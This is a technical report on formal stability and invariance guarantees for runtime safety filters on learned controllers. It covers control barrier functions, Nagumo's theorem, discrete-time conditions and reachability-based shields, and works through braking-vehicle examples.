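# Formal stability and invariance guarantees for runtime safety filters on learned controllers

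## What a safety filter does and what a proof about it claims

A safety filter is software that sits between a controller and the machine it drives, and changes any command that could lead the machine to violate a safety constraint. The controllers in this report are learned policies, often neural networks, which engineers train on data instead of deriving from equations of motion. A learned policy can cope with a wider range of conditions than a classical controller, but it is at least partly a black box, and it is hard to prove things about its behaviour. Testing is not an easy substitute for proof. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to show that an automated car is acceptably safe. With a safety filter, designers prove something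 about the filter and the machine, and leave the policy out of the proof.

The property claimed in such a proof differs from one filter to the next. It may be that the machine never leaves a certain set of states, that it settles where it should, or that all its possible motions over the next few seconds stay inside allowed bounds. A filter can have one of these properties without the others.

### The loop

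The filter works in a cycle that repeats many times a second. Sensors and estimation software deliver the state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds that is enough to predict how the machine will move. The policy reads x and proposes a command, such as a motor torque. The filter takes the state and the proposal and outputs a command u, which may differ from the proposal. The machine executes u, which changes its state, and the cycle starts again. In *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues write the filter as a function u = κ(x, u_des), where u_des is the proposed command. The formula does not depend on where the proposal comes from, so the same filter can supervise a neural network, a hand-designed controller or a person with a joystick.

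*The Safety Filter* (Hsu, Hu and Fisac, 2023) distinguishes a filter's monitor, which tests whether the proposed command is safe, from its intervention scheme, which replaces a command that fails the test. Both usually rely on a fallback, a control strategy whose only purpose is to keep the machine safe. Some filters intervene by switching to the fallback, while others look for the safe command closest to the proposed one.

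An ideal filter would minimize the total departure from the policy's proposals over the whole run. Wabersich and colleagues computed this ideal for a simulated inverted pendulum whose controller applied full torque in alternating directions for six seconds. The ideal filter overrode the proposals for the first 1.8 seconds and then let all later ones through, which was possible only because it had every future proposal in advance. A real filter receives only the current proposal, so it evaluates one command at a time and generally has to intervene more often.

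### Why meeting the constraint now is not enough

Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and moving towards it at v metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by at most 2 m/s². The safety requirement is d ≥ 0, and the constraint set is the set of all states that satisfy it.

At 4 m/s the vehicle needs v²/(2·2) = 16/4 = 4 m to stop. Doubling the speed to 8 m/s quadruples this distance to 16 m. If the vehicle is 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s, it satisfies the constraint but will hit the wall at 2 m/s even under full braking. A filter that checked only d ≥ 0 would not detect the problem until impact. The states from which the vehicle can still avoid the wall are those with d ≥ v²/4 and those with d ≥ 0 in which it is stationary or backing away. They form a safe set, meaning a subset of the constraint set from which some allowed command always keeps the state inside the subset.

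On the edge of this set, for instance at 4 m and 4 m/s, only full braking can still prevent a collision. Further inside, the filter can allow any command from the policy for the moment. Hess and colleagues simulated the same situation with a maximum deceleration of 5 m/s² and a policy that never brakes. Their vehicle started 8 m from the obstacle at 6 m/s, and a filter that waits as long as it safely can has to start braking 3.6 m before the obstacle.

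A machine usually has many safe sets. One contains only the states in which the vehicle is stationary on the right side of the wall, and a filter built on it would keep the vehicle safe by preventing it from moving. The largest safe set contains every state from which safety is still possible, and a filter built on it would override only the commands that would make the machine leave the set. Hsu and colleagues note that computing this filter takes too much computation for most machines of practical interest. Much of the research on safety filters looks for smaller sets that still leave the machine enough room to work.

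### Invariance, stability and reachable sets

For a given machine and controller, a set of states is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it for all later times. For example, if the vehicle's controller brakes fully whenever d has fallen to v²/4, the set of states with d ≥ v²/4 is forward invariant.

A set is control invariant if, from every state in it, some allowed sequence of commands keeps the state in the set. This property does not depend on the controller, so the set d ≥ v²/4 is control invariant even with a policy that never brakes, although it is not forward invariant under that policy. The constraint set d ≥ 0 is not control invariant, because from some of its states, such as 3 m at 4 m/s, no allowed sequence of commands keeps the state in the set. The job of a safety filter is to take a control invariant set inside the constraint set and make it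 forward invariant, whatever the policy proposes.

Asymptotic stability is about an equilibrium, a state in which the machine can rest. Suppose the task is to park 10 m from the wall. The parked state is asymptotically stable if a vehicle that starts near it stays near it and converges to it. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, express this as a bound on the distance from the equilibrium after k time steps:

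‖x_k − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x_0 − x̄‖, k)

Here x̄ is the equilibrium, x_0 the starting state, and β a function that grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as k increases. One usually proves such a bound by finding a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every trajectory until the machine reaches the equilibrium. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the machine converges to the equilibrium.

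Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, relate invariance to stability using computer science's distinction between safety properties, which mean that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which mean that something good eventually does. Invariance is an example of safety, and asymptotic stability is an example of liveness. Neither implies the other. A vehicle that shuttles endlessly between 10 m and 20 m from a wall is safe but never settles. A badly damped parking controller may have a stable equilibrium 1 m from the wall but overshoot it by 2 m, driving the vehicle through the wall before it settles. However, a forward invariant region of attraction that contains no forbidden state is also a safe set, and designers often obtain their safe sets this way.

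Containment of forward reachable sets is a guarantee for a given start, control strategy and period of time. The forward reachable set contains every state the machine could be in, given the disturbances the model allows. Suppose the vehicle is 6 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s when it begins to brake, and its brakes can deliver between 1.6 and 2.4 m/s². It will stop after travelling between 3.3 m and 5 m. After 2.5 seconds, the reachable set therefore consists of states at rest between 1 m and 2.7 m from the wall, and no trajectory has touched the wall. This guarantee covers only the 2.5 seconds, but it extends to all later times because the reachable set ends inside a known safe set, that of stationary vehicles.

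### Nagumo's boundary condition

Checking invariance from the definition would require following every trajectory forever. In 1942, Mitio Nagumo published a theorem that replaces this with a check on the set's boundary. A closed set is forward invariant if and only if, at every boundary point, the state's velocity points into the set or along its edge. This velocity is the rate of change of the whole state, f(x) in the equation of motion ẋ = f(x), where f already includes the controller.

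Let h be a differentiable function that is non-negative exactly on the set, so that h(x) = 0 marks the boundary. If the gradient ∇h(x) is nowhere zero on the boundary, the condition reads:

ḣ(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ 0 for every x with h(x) = 0

For a vehicle moving towards the wall, h = d − v²/4. Since d falls at the rate v, and v changes at the rate a (negative when braking), ḣ = −v(1 + a/2). On the boundary of the set, coasting gives ḣ = −v, so the state leaves the set. Braking at 1 m/s² gives ḣ = −v/2, which is still negative. Only full braking, a = −2 m/s², brings ḣ up to zero and keeps the state on the boundary until the vehicle stops at the wall.

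*Characterizing Positively Invariant Sets* (Ghorbal and Sogokon, 2020) sets out the conditions the theorem needs. The gradient of h must be nonzero on the boundary, which excludes cases such as h(x) = −x³, which describes the numbers x ≤ 0. Its gradient vanishes at the boundary x = 0, so ḣ is zero there even for a steady drift to the right, which leaves the set at once. The equation of motion must also have a unique solution from each starting state. Under ẋ = 3x^(2/3), a state at x = 0 can stay there or leave the set along x = t³, and the boundary condition holds at x = 0 in both cases. Where the boundary has corners and the gradient is unavailable, the theorem uses the tangent cone instead, roughly the collection of directions that point from x into the set or along it. *Navigation in Unknown Environments Using Safety Velocity Cones* (2020) builds a filter from this version by projecting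 the proposed velocity onto the cone.

Wabersich and colleagues point out that the theorem does not carry over in general to discrete-time models. A state well inside the set can cross the boundary in a single step, so proofs for these models have to constrain the next state itself.

Nagumo's condition yields the simplest safety filter. The filter uses a set S and a trusted controller that satisfies the condition on the boundary of S with commands the machine can execute. It applies the trusted controller when the state is on the boundary or the proposed command exceeds the machine's limits, and otherwise passes the proposed command through. At the boundary, the velocity therefore always points inward or along the edge, so S is forward invariant, and the proof does not depend on the policy. A policy that keeps pushing outward could make the filter switch infinitely often in a finite time,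 so the filter usually holds the trusted controller for a short interval once it has taken over. In the pendulum simulation of Wabersich and colleagues, that interval was 0.01 seconds. The pendulum stayed within its limits, but the torque switched rapidly between the proposed and corrected values.

### The general form of the theorems

Hsu and colleagues prove a result that applies to most filters with a worst-case guarantee. Their monitor may accept a command only if the machine is not already in a forbidden state and the fallback could still keep it safe after the command, against every disturbance in the model. Whenever the fallback's own command passes this test, the filter must output a command that passes. If the fallback's command passes at the start, the machine stays out of the forbidden states "for all possible task policies". This holds because every accepted command leaves the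 machine in a state from which the fallback still works, so the fallback is always available, even if the filter never uses it.

Stated in full, theorems of this type have the following premises, each of which the braking vehicle can put to the test.

1. The model of the machine is right within stated bounds. If the road slopes downhill and the slope takes 0.4 m/s² off the braking, the vehicle needs 5 m to stop from 4 m/s, and a filter that expects 4 m brakes too late.
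2. The filter knows the state. If a range sensor reads half a metre too long, braking starts half a metre late and the vehicle reaches the wall at about 1.4 m/s.
3. The machine starts in the safe set. From 3 m at 4 m/s no filter can help.
4. The actuators suffice. A safe set computed for brakes of 5 m/s² lets the vehicle come within 1.6 m of the wall at 4 m/s, where brakes of 2 m/s² cannot stop it.
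5. The filter computes its answer in time. At 4 m/s a delay of a quarter of a second costs a metre.

Given all five, the property holds whatever action the policy proposes. Some theorems assume a probability distribution for the disturbance instead of fixed bounds, so they guarantee only that the machine stays safe with at least a stated probability.

Authors differ in how openly they list these premises. Wabersich and colleagues explicitly assume continuous, direct measurement of the state. Hess and colleagues do the same, and add that the probability of an uncontrollable hazard drops to zero only if the sets in the proof are completely known and accurately measured, which they call an idealisation. The proofs also cover only the forbidden states that the designers specified. Hsu and colleagues answer the complaint that this demands "absolute safety" by treating a guarantee as a list of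 conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. This seems the right way to read all of these theorems, though it does not tell us how often a real machine meets the conditions.

### Why the policy can be a black box for invariance but usually not for stability

A system violates invariance at an identifiable moment, when its state crosses the boundary of the safe set. The filter can prevent this by controlling what happens at the boundary, without information about the policy's earlier or later behaviour. A failure to converge has no such moment, because a vehicle that has not yet parked, for example, may still park later.

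No theorem can promise convergence for every policy if the filter passes safe commands unchanged. For example, if the task is to park 10 m from a wall but the policy stops the vehicle at 20 m and leaves it there, the filter does not interfere because standing still is safe, and the vehicle never reaches its target. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) states that while the safety constraint is inactive, the loop is exactly the one that the nominal controller (the controller inside the filter) would produce alone, and the analysis assumes that this controller already performs well there. Stability results for filtered loops therefore typically start from a nominal controller that stabilises the machine without the filter. This is hard to prove for a neural network, and it does not guarantee convergence with the filter, which can create new resting points away from the target,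 as *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) shows.

A filter could enforce convergence for an arbitrary policy by also requiring a Lyapunov function to decrease at every step. It would then have to override safe commands that don't decrease the function, taking over part of the policy's task.

### The main families of filter

The families differ mostly in how they represent the safe set.

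- Hamilton-Jacobi reachability filters compute the largest safe set in advance, as the outcome of a game between the controller and the worst possible disturbance.
- Control barrier function filters use a function h like the one above, and pick the command closest to the proposal among those that do not let h fall too fast.
- Predictive safety filters never write the safe set down, and accept a command only if they can plan a safe continuation that ends in a small set already known to be safe.
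- Switching filters pass the policy's commands until a monitor finds that the next one might go beyond what a simple backup controller can repair, and then hand over to that controller.
- Filters with learned certificates replace the hand-derived function by a neural network, and offer no worst-case guarantee until someone has verified the network or added a check at runtime.

Wabersich and colleagues tried several of these on their pendulum. The switching filter, whose safe set covered only a small part of the allowed states, and a predictive filter that planned two steps ahead changed the proposed torques most. The filters with the largest safe sets changed them least. A barrier function removed the chattering, but its safe set was smaller than the reachability filter's. The predictive filter with a 20-step horizon combined a large safe set with smooth commands, but it needed several orders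 of magnitude more computation while the pendulum was running.

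## Control barrier functions: invariance from a condition on each command

A filter built on Nagumo's condition acts only on the boundary of the safe set, so it overrides the policy abruptly. A control barrier function (CBF) spreads the correction over the interior of the set. The policy may let h fall quickly far from the boundary, but the permitted rate of decrease shrinks to zero as h does. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form. That form reduces safety to one linear inequality on the command, which a filter can enforce with little computation.

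### The definition

The theory covers machines whose equation of motion has the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, with u in U

Here f describes how the state moves without a command, g describes how the command acts on it, and U contains the commands that the actuators can deliver. By the chain rule, h changes at the rate

ḣ(x, u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u

where L_f h = ∇h·f is the part that the command cannot influence and L_g h = ∇h·g measures the command's leverage over h.

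Let D be a region that contains the safe set. The function h is a CBF on D if there is a strictly increasing function α, with α(0) = 0, such that at every x in D some command u in U satisfies

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The usual choice is α(h) = γh, where the gain γ has units of 1 per second. With this choice, h can decrease inside the safe set, but no faster than γh. The inequality becomes Nagumo's condition on the boundary and requires h to increase outside the set.

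Older definitions required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set, which Ames and colleagues call stronger than necessary in their 2019 survey. In the example of the vehicle that approaches a wall and can brake at 2 m/s², the barrier is again h = d − v²/4, extended by h = d for when the vehicle is stationary or backing away. Requiring ḣ ≥ 0 would make the vehicle brake fully whenever it moves forward, even 100 m from the wall.

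### The invariance theorem and its proof

The safe set is forward invariant if h is a CBF whose gradient is nonzero on the boundary, the controller's command satisfies the inequality at every state, and the controller is Lipschitz continuous. Lipschitz continuity means that over any small region, the controller's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the state.

The proof follows h along a trajectory and compares it with an exponential. Write η(t) = h(x(t)) and take α(h) = γh.

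1. The inequality gives η̇ ≥ −γη. This step uses the differentiability of h, the correctness of f and g, exact knowledge of the state, and the fact that the inequality holds at every state the trajectory visits.
2. Therefore d/dt(e^(γt)η) = e^(γt)(η̇ + γη) ≥ 0, so e^(γt)η never decreases.
3. It follows that η(t) ≥ e^(−γt)η(0). If the machine starts in the safe set, η(0) ≥ 0, and η stays non-negative.

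For a general α, the solution of ẏ = −α(y) with y(0) = η(0) replaces the exponential. This solution cannot fall below zero because α(0) = 0.

The first step has a gap if the designer has checked the inequality only on the safe set, because the inequality then applies only while the trajectory stays in the set, which is what the proof is meant to establish. *Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) closes the gap by requiring the inequality on an open neighbourhood of the set. A trajectory that left the set would pass through η = 0 and then spend some time at η < 0 within the neighbourhood. This is impossible because the inequality forces η to rise wherever it is negative in the neighbourhood, so η cannot fall from zero to a negative value. This version requires only that the filtered system be continuous.

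The 2017 proof uses Nagumo's theorem, which requires the inequality only on the boundary. The proof therefore depends on the theorem's two conditions, unique solutions (which Lipschitz continuity provides) and a nonzero gradient on the boundary. Ames and colleagues point out that the 2017 paper did not state the gradient condition.

The two examples that wrongly pass a careless boundary check, ẋ = 1 with h = −x³ and ẋ = 3x^(2/3) with h = −x, also satisfy ḣ ≥ −α(h) everywhere in the set x ≤ 0, with α(h) = 3h^(2/3). Both violate the inequality just outside the set, so checking it on a neighbourhood of the set would have rejected them.

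The theorem also has a converse. If the safe set is compact (closed and bounded), the gradient of h is nonzero on its boundary, and some controller makes the set forward invariant, then h is a CBF on the set. Requiring a CBF therefore rules out no set of this kind that another method could keep safe. Boundedness matters because α sets a single limit on how fast h can fall at all states with the same value of h. On an unbounded set, the unavoidable rate of fall may grow without limit across those states.

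### The quadratic program and its closed form

The CBF-QP, the quadratic program at the centre of the filter, picks the admissible command closest to the proposal u_des:

minimize ½‖u − u_des‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

With one constraint and no limits on the command, it has a solution that one can write down. Let

ψ = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_des + α(h(x))

be the margin by which the proposal meets the condition. If ψ ≥ 0, the filter passes the proposal. If ψ < 0, the best command lies on the edge of the admissible half-space, and the shortest way there runs along the half-space's normal, L_g hᵀ. Setting u = u_des + λL_g hᵀ and requiring equality in the constraint gives ψ + λ‖L_g h‖² = 0. Both cases together read

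u = u_des + (max(0, −ψ)/‖L_g h‖²)·L_g hᵀ

If L_g h = 0, the formula would divide by zero. In that case the command has no effect on ḣ, so either every command meets the condition or none does. The definition of a CBF guarantees that at least one does, so every command meets it.

If the vehicle is 5 m from the wall and approaching it at 4 m/s, with γ = 1 per second, and the policy commands an acceleration of 1 m/s², then h = 5 − 4 = 1, L_f h = −v = −4 and L_g h = −v/2 = −2. The margin is ψ = −4 − 2 + 1 = −5, and the correction is (5/4)·(−2) = −2.5. The filter outputs u = 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the vehicle brakes at 1.5 m/s². The condition for this state is u ≤ −1.5, so any stronger acceleration command would produce the same output.

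For v > 0, the condition is u ≤ −2 + 2γh/v. If the policy holds a constant 4 m/s, a filter with gain γ = 1 starts braking 8 m from the wall, gently at first. With γ = 10, it starts braking at 4.4 m, close to the 4 m at which only full braking can prevent a collision. A lower gain makes interventions smoother but restricts the policy more. The safe set and the guarantee are the same for both gains.

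### What continuity demands of the policy and the filter

The theorem is about the filtered controller, which includes the policy. An ordinary feedforward neural network is Lipschitz continuous, but a policy that chooses between a few discrete actions is not, and its jumps pass through the filter to the machine. The Nagumo argument does not allow jumps in the command, but the comparison argument does, as long as the equation of motion still has a solution along which the inequality holds at almost every instant.

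The quadratic program can also introduce discontinuities. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions under which its solution is Lipschitz continuous. With the braking barrier, the filter is discontinuous at one state, standstill against the wall. At d = 0 and v = 0, h and ḣ are both zero whatever the command, so every command satisfies the condition and the filter passes a request to accelerate at 1 m/s². But on the boundary at a speed of 1 mm/s, the filter applies full braking, so its output jumps from 1 to −2 m/s² between neighbouring states.

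In theory this does little harm, because a trajectory that starts with h > 0 stays above e^(−γt)h(0) and so never reaches the bad state in finite time. If a trajectory starts exactly on the boundary, however, it does reach the bad state, where the equations have no solution. The vehicle cannot remain at rest, because the command at rest is 1 m/s², and it cannot move forward, because the command at any forward speed is −2 m/s² or lower.

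A digital filter behaves differently because it computes a command and holds it for a cycle. With a cycle of 0.1 s, the vehicle at the wall accelerates for the whole cycle before the filter computes the next command. By then it is 5 mm into the wall and moving at 0.1 m/s, and full braking takes another 2.5 mm. The vehicle comes to rest 7.5 mm too far, where h = −0.0075. The condition now requires h to rise, but ḣ is still zero for every command, so the quadratic program has no solution. The vehicle's next action depends on how the programmer handled solver failures.

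The definition that Ong and colleagues use would have exposed this. It requires that at every state of the safe set, some command satisfies the strict inequality ḣ > −α(h). At standstill against the wall, this becomes 0 > 0, so the braking function is not a CBF under their definition. The inequality is strict so that some command always satisfies the condition with a margin, which makes the solution of the quadratic program continuous and lets the condition also hold in a neighbourhood of the set.

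### Commands the actuators can deliver

The closed form assumes unlimited commands. For a real machine, the quadratic program also needs the constraint that u lies in U. The definition of a CBF requires a suitable command in U at every state in D, so the program always has a solution there, provided the function has been shown to meet the definition with the machine's true limits.

The braking barrier passes this check on the safe set because h ≥ 0 there, so the bound −2 + 2γh/v never drops below −2 m/s². This follows from the definition of h as the smallest distance from the wall that the vehicle would reach if it braked fully from now on. Ames and colleagues derived a similar braking-distance barrier in 2017 for a car with limited acceleration, and the 2019 survey generalizes the construction to any fixed evasive manoeuvre.

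A more convenient barrier may fail when braking is limited. For adaptive cruise control, the survey uses h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead and τ is a minimum time gap. If that vehicle is stationary, ḣ = −v − τu, and the condition on the boundary becomes u ≤ −v/τ. With τ = 1 s and a speed of 4 m/s, the filter has to brake at 4 m/s², twice the brakes' limit. For these brakes, h is therefore a CBF only up to 2 m/s, although it would be one at any speed if braking were unlimited. Raising τ to 2 s makes it valid up to 4 m/s, but at that speed the vehicle must keep 8 m from the obstacle, double its stopping distance.

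Actuator limits also weaken a benefit that Ames and colleagues claim for CBFs. Because h must rise outside the safe set, a machine that noise has pushed out is driven back in. The theorem proves that the set is asymptotically stable in D, provided D extends beyond the set. The vehicle 3 m from the wall at 4 m/s has h = −1, and with γ = 1 the condition calls for braking at 2.5 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver. The same problem arises for any barrier whose safe set is as large as the actuators allow. On the boundary of such a set, the strongest admissible command only just keeps h from falling, and outside the set no command makes h rise. To allow some recovery, a designer has to compute the barrier for weaker brakes than the vehicle has and accept a smaller safe set.

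Sum-of-squares programming can search for a barrier when nobody can write one down by hand. It assumes that h, the equation of motion, the constraint and a trial controller are all polynomials. A polynomial that equals a sum of squares is non-negative everywhere, so expressing the CBF conditions in this form proves them at all states. Software can search for such expressions efficiently if the unknowns enter linearly. Here some unknowns multiply each other, so the usual procedure fixes one factor, solves for the rest, and then swaps. Ames and colleagues cite barriers for lane keeping and cruise control that researchers found this way.

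### When the command acts only through acceleration

The simplest candidate for the vehicle is h = d, the constraint itself. Its derivative, ḣ = −v, does not contain the command, so the filter cannot change whether the condition −v ≥ −γd holds at that instant. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the command appears. It is 2 for d and for most constraints on the position of a robot whose motors produce forces.

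For higher relative degrees, one builds a cascade of functions. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, write it for relative degree r as

φ₁ = h, φ₂ = φ̇₁ + γ₁φ₁, …, φ_r = φ̇_(r−1) + γ_(r−1)φ_(r−1)

and require the command to satisfy φ̇_r + γ_rφ_r ≥ 0, with positive gains γ₁ to γ_r. This is an exponential CBF. A high-order CBF replaces the products γ_iφ_i by more general increasing functions of φ_i. The proof repeats the comparison argument from the end of the cascade to the beginning. The condition on the command keeps φ_r non-negative, which means that φ̇_(r−1) ≥ −γ_(r−1)φ_(r−1), which keeps φ_(r−1) non-negative, and so on down to h.

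Every link needs its function to be non-negative at the start. The theorem therefore makes invariant only the set where φ₁ to φ_r are all non-negative, which is smaller than the set h ≥ 0. For the vehicle, φ₂ = γ₁d − v, so the guarantee covers the states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ γ₁d. This is the time-gap barrier again, with τ = 1/γ₁. The condition on the command is

u ≤ γ₁γ₂d − (γ₁ + γ₂)v

At standstill against the wall it gives u ≤ 0, so this filter does not have the braking barrier's flaw.

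Ames and colleagues turn the restriction on the starting state into a rule for choosing the gains. A vehicle that starts 5 m from the wall at 4 m/s needs γ₁ ≥ 4/5 = 0.8 per second. But on the edge of the set, where v = γ₁d, the vehicle has to brake at γ₁v. Brakes of 2 m/s² can do this at 4 m/s only if γ₁ ≤ 0.5. No gain meets both requirements, although the braking-distance barrier handles the same start. A cascade is easy to write down for a wide class of machines, but it does not account for actuator limits, so the designer ends up with a smaller safe set or an infeasible program.

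Choi and colleagues write that higher gains make the condition less restrictive but more short-sighted. They also show that a filter can keep h non-negative while state variables outside the cascade grow without bound.

A robot walking on stepping stones is a demanding example with relative degree 2. It must land each foot on a small target, and an error of a few centimetres makes it fall. This requirement applies only at the end of the step, while a CBF constrains the whole motion. Ames and colleagues therefore define two circles so that a foot staying inside one and outside the other during the swing must land on the stone. Each circle gives a barrier function of the foot's position, which an exponential CBF enforces. In simulations of the bipedal robot DURUS, both functions stayed non-negative while the robot crossed stones at varying distances.

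### Several constraints at once

With several barriers, the quadratic program has one inequality for each. Even if each barrier is a valid control barrier function on its own, there may be no single command that satisfies all the inequalities.

The first vehicle is again 5 m from the wall, moving at 4 m/s. A second vehicle follows 1 m behind at a constant 4 m/s. The braking barrier with γ = 1 requires u ≤ −1.5, while a cascade for the gap between the vehicles, with both gains at 1 per second, requires u ≥ −1. No command meets both conditions, so the program has no solution, even though the braking barrier and both functions of the gap cascade are positive.

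Higher gains would temporarily allow a command that satisfies both constraints, but the follower never stops, so the first vehicle must eventually hit the wall or be hit from behind. The states that are safe with respect to the wall form a control invariant set, and so do those that are safe with respect to the follower, but their intersection is not control invariant. In other cases, a strategy that satisfies both safety requirements exists, but badly chosen gains make the program infeasible. Infeasibility alone is not enough to distinguish the two cases.

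Ong and colleagues prove that the filter with several strict constraints is continuous if the program is feasible, and leave when it is feasible to other research. Their own contribution is to replace the number h(x) with a symmetric matrix H(x). The machine is safe while H(x) is positive semidefinite, which means vᵀH(x)v ≥ 0 for every vector v. The command must make Ḣ(x, u) + cH(x) positive semidefinite for some constant c > 0. For each fixed v, the number vᵀHv then satisfies the scalar inequality, so the scalar argument proves invariance for every v. The filter must solve a semidefinite program, which is harder than a quadratic program but still convex.

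The matrix form can handle some safe sets that are difficult for an ordinary h. For example, a group of drones stays connected as long as the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix describing its communication links is positive. This eigenvalue is not differentiable in the drones' positions where it equals another eigenvalue, so it cannot serve as an ordinary h, but the matrix itself is differentiable. The matrix form can also handle requirements joined by "or", such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, for which earlier continuous filters had to shrink the safe set. Ong and colleagues tested their filters for both uses in simulation and on hardware.

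For requirements joined by "and", the matrix has the separate barriers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The definition then requires a single command that strictly meets all the conditions. The compatibility of the conditions is therefore a premise of the theorem, and the designer still has to establish it for the specific machine.

### Discrete time

Digital controllers act in steps, and a model of the form x_(k+1) = F(x_k, u_k) has no derivative to constrain. The discrete-time condition bounds the change in h over one step. With a linear α it reads

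h(x_(k+1)) ≥ (1 − s)h(x_k), with 0 < s ≤ 1

By induction h(x_k) ≥ (1 − s)^k h(x_0), so a machine that starts in the safe set stays in it at every later step. The proof is shorter than in continuous time and needs neither Lipschitz continuity nor a nonzero gradient, but it does not cover the time between steps. At s = 1 the condition requires only that the next state lie in the set, while values near zero make the filter intervene early and gently.

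With the vehicle at 5 m and 4 m/s, steps of half a second, and s = ½, the next position and speed are 3 − u/8 and 4 + u/2. For commands that do not make the vehicle reverse, the condition h ≥ ½ at the next step becomes u² + 18u + 24 ≤ 0. The filter must brake at 1.45 m/s² or more, which is close to the continuous-time answer.

The condition here is quadratic in the command, whereas in continuous time it was linear. In continuous time the command enters ḣ linearly whatever the shape of h, so the filter's problem is always a convex quadratic program. In discrete time the command passes through h itself. The problem is convex if the next state depends linearly on the command and h is concave, as in the braking example. It is generally not convex when the dynamics are nonlinear in the command or when the machine has to stay outside something. Consider a robot with position p that moves to p +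 Tu in a step of length T and must avoid a disc of radius r around the origin. With h = ‖p‖² − r², the condition is

‖p + Tu‖² ≥ r² + (1 − s)h(p)

This excludes a disc from the space of commands. If the policy proposes a command at the center of that disc, corrections in all directions are equally good, and a small change in the state can make the filter switch from one to another. In general, a solver may also stop at a correction that is only locally optimal.

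For linear systems with convex constraints, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) avoid the difficulty in *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*. They start with a convex control invariant set that contains the origin in its interior, which existing methods can compute. They define h at each state as one minus the factor by which the set must be scaled to put that state on its boundary. This function is concave, equals 1 at the origin and 0 on the boundary of the original set, and they prove that it is a CBF for exactly that set. When the set has flat faces, the filter is a quadratic program. On an electric motor drive with a sampling period of 150 microseconds, it took at most 28 microseconds to compute a command. They also prove recovery from outside the set, but this requires a larger set that stays invariant under an additional disturbance, which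 is another form of reserve in the actuators.

### Solutions that stop, and machines that jump

The 2019 survey's definition of forward invariance requires a trajectory to stay in the set only while the equation of motion has a solution, which may be for a finite time. Under ẋ = x², for example, a state that starts at x = 1 stays in the set x ≥ 0 and satisfies the CBF inequality with h = x throughout, but it goes to infinity in one second. If the set is compact and the filtered system is Lipschitz continuous, the solution exists for all time.

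The distinction becomes important for hybrid systems, whose state sometimes changes continuously and sometimes jumps, as when a robot's foot strikes the ground. A model of such a system defines where the state may flow and where it may jump. If the state reaches a point where it can do neither, the solution ends. *Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Geometric Hybrid Systems* (Jirwankar, Ochoa and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two properties. A set is forward pre-invariant if every solution that starts in it stays in it for as long as the solution lasts. It is forward invariant if, in addition, every such solution that cannot be extended further is complete, meaning that it continues forever or makes infinitely many jumps.

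Pre-invariance is weaker because a filter can satisfy it by leaving the model without a solution. If no solution starts from a given state, the claim that every solution from that state stays in the set is vacuously true. This happens with the braking filter at standstill against the wall. The physical machine continues to operate even when its model has no solution, so a proof of pre-invariance alone doesn't guarantee anything about what happens next.

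Jirwankar and colleagues prove that commands satisfying several barrier conditions, during flows and at jumps, make the safe set forward pre-invariant, even if the barrier functions are not differentiable everywhere. They also give additional conditions under which solutions exist and are complete. Their example is a pendulum that strikes a wall, where the filter chooses the force during the swing and the fraction of its speed that the pendulum keeps at each impact. A solution with infinitely many impacts counts as complete even if they all occur within a finite time.

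## Computing the largest safe set: safety games and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

A designer who uses a control barrier function must first find one, and the safe set it describes may be much smaller than the largest one possible. The designer can also compute the largest safe set directly. The computation starts with the constraint set and deletes every state from which no command is certain to keep the machine inside the set. Some of the remaining states may then have no command that is certain to keep the machine inside the smaller set, so the computation repeats this step until it deletes nothing.

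Every remaining state then has a command that leads to a remaining state, whatever the disturbance, so the remaining set is safe. It also contains every other safe set. As long as all states of a safe set S remain, each has a command that keeps the machine in S, so the next round deletes none of them.

For a model with finitely many states, computing the largest safe set means solving a safety game. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the set for continuous states, representing it with a function instead of a list of states.

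### Shields on finite models

Suppose a robot stands in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, and cell 0 is a pit. In each step it moves one cell towards the pit, stays, or moves one cell away. Cell 5 ends at a wall, so moving away from the pit there has no effect. After the robot moves, wind may push it towards the pit, by up to two cells if it began the step in cell 1 or 2, and by up to one if it began in cell 3, 4 or 5.

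1. From cell 1, the best command takes the robot to cell 2, and a gust of two cells blows it into the pit. The first round deletes cell 1.
2. From cell 2, the robot can move to cell 3, but a gust can push it back to cell 1. The second round deletes cell 2.
3. From cell 3, moving away ends in cell 3 or 4. The third round deletes nothing.

The largest safe set is therefore cells 3, 4 and 5. A filter built on this set permits only moving away in cell 3, moving away or staying in cell 4, and any action in cell 5. A filter that checked only one step ahead would have let the robot into cell 2, because a robot that moves away from cell 2 cannot reach the pit in a single step.

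*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) builds such filters, called shields, for reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trying actions and collecting rewards. The paper sets up a game between the agent and its environment, which in the corridor is the wind. The agent wins if it never enters a forbidden state, and the winning region is the set of states from which it can win whatever the environment does. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to work from 2015 and describes the shield as the maximally permissive winning strategy, which allows every action that keeps the game in the winning region.

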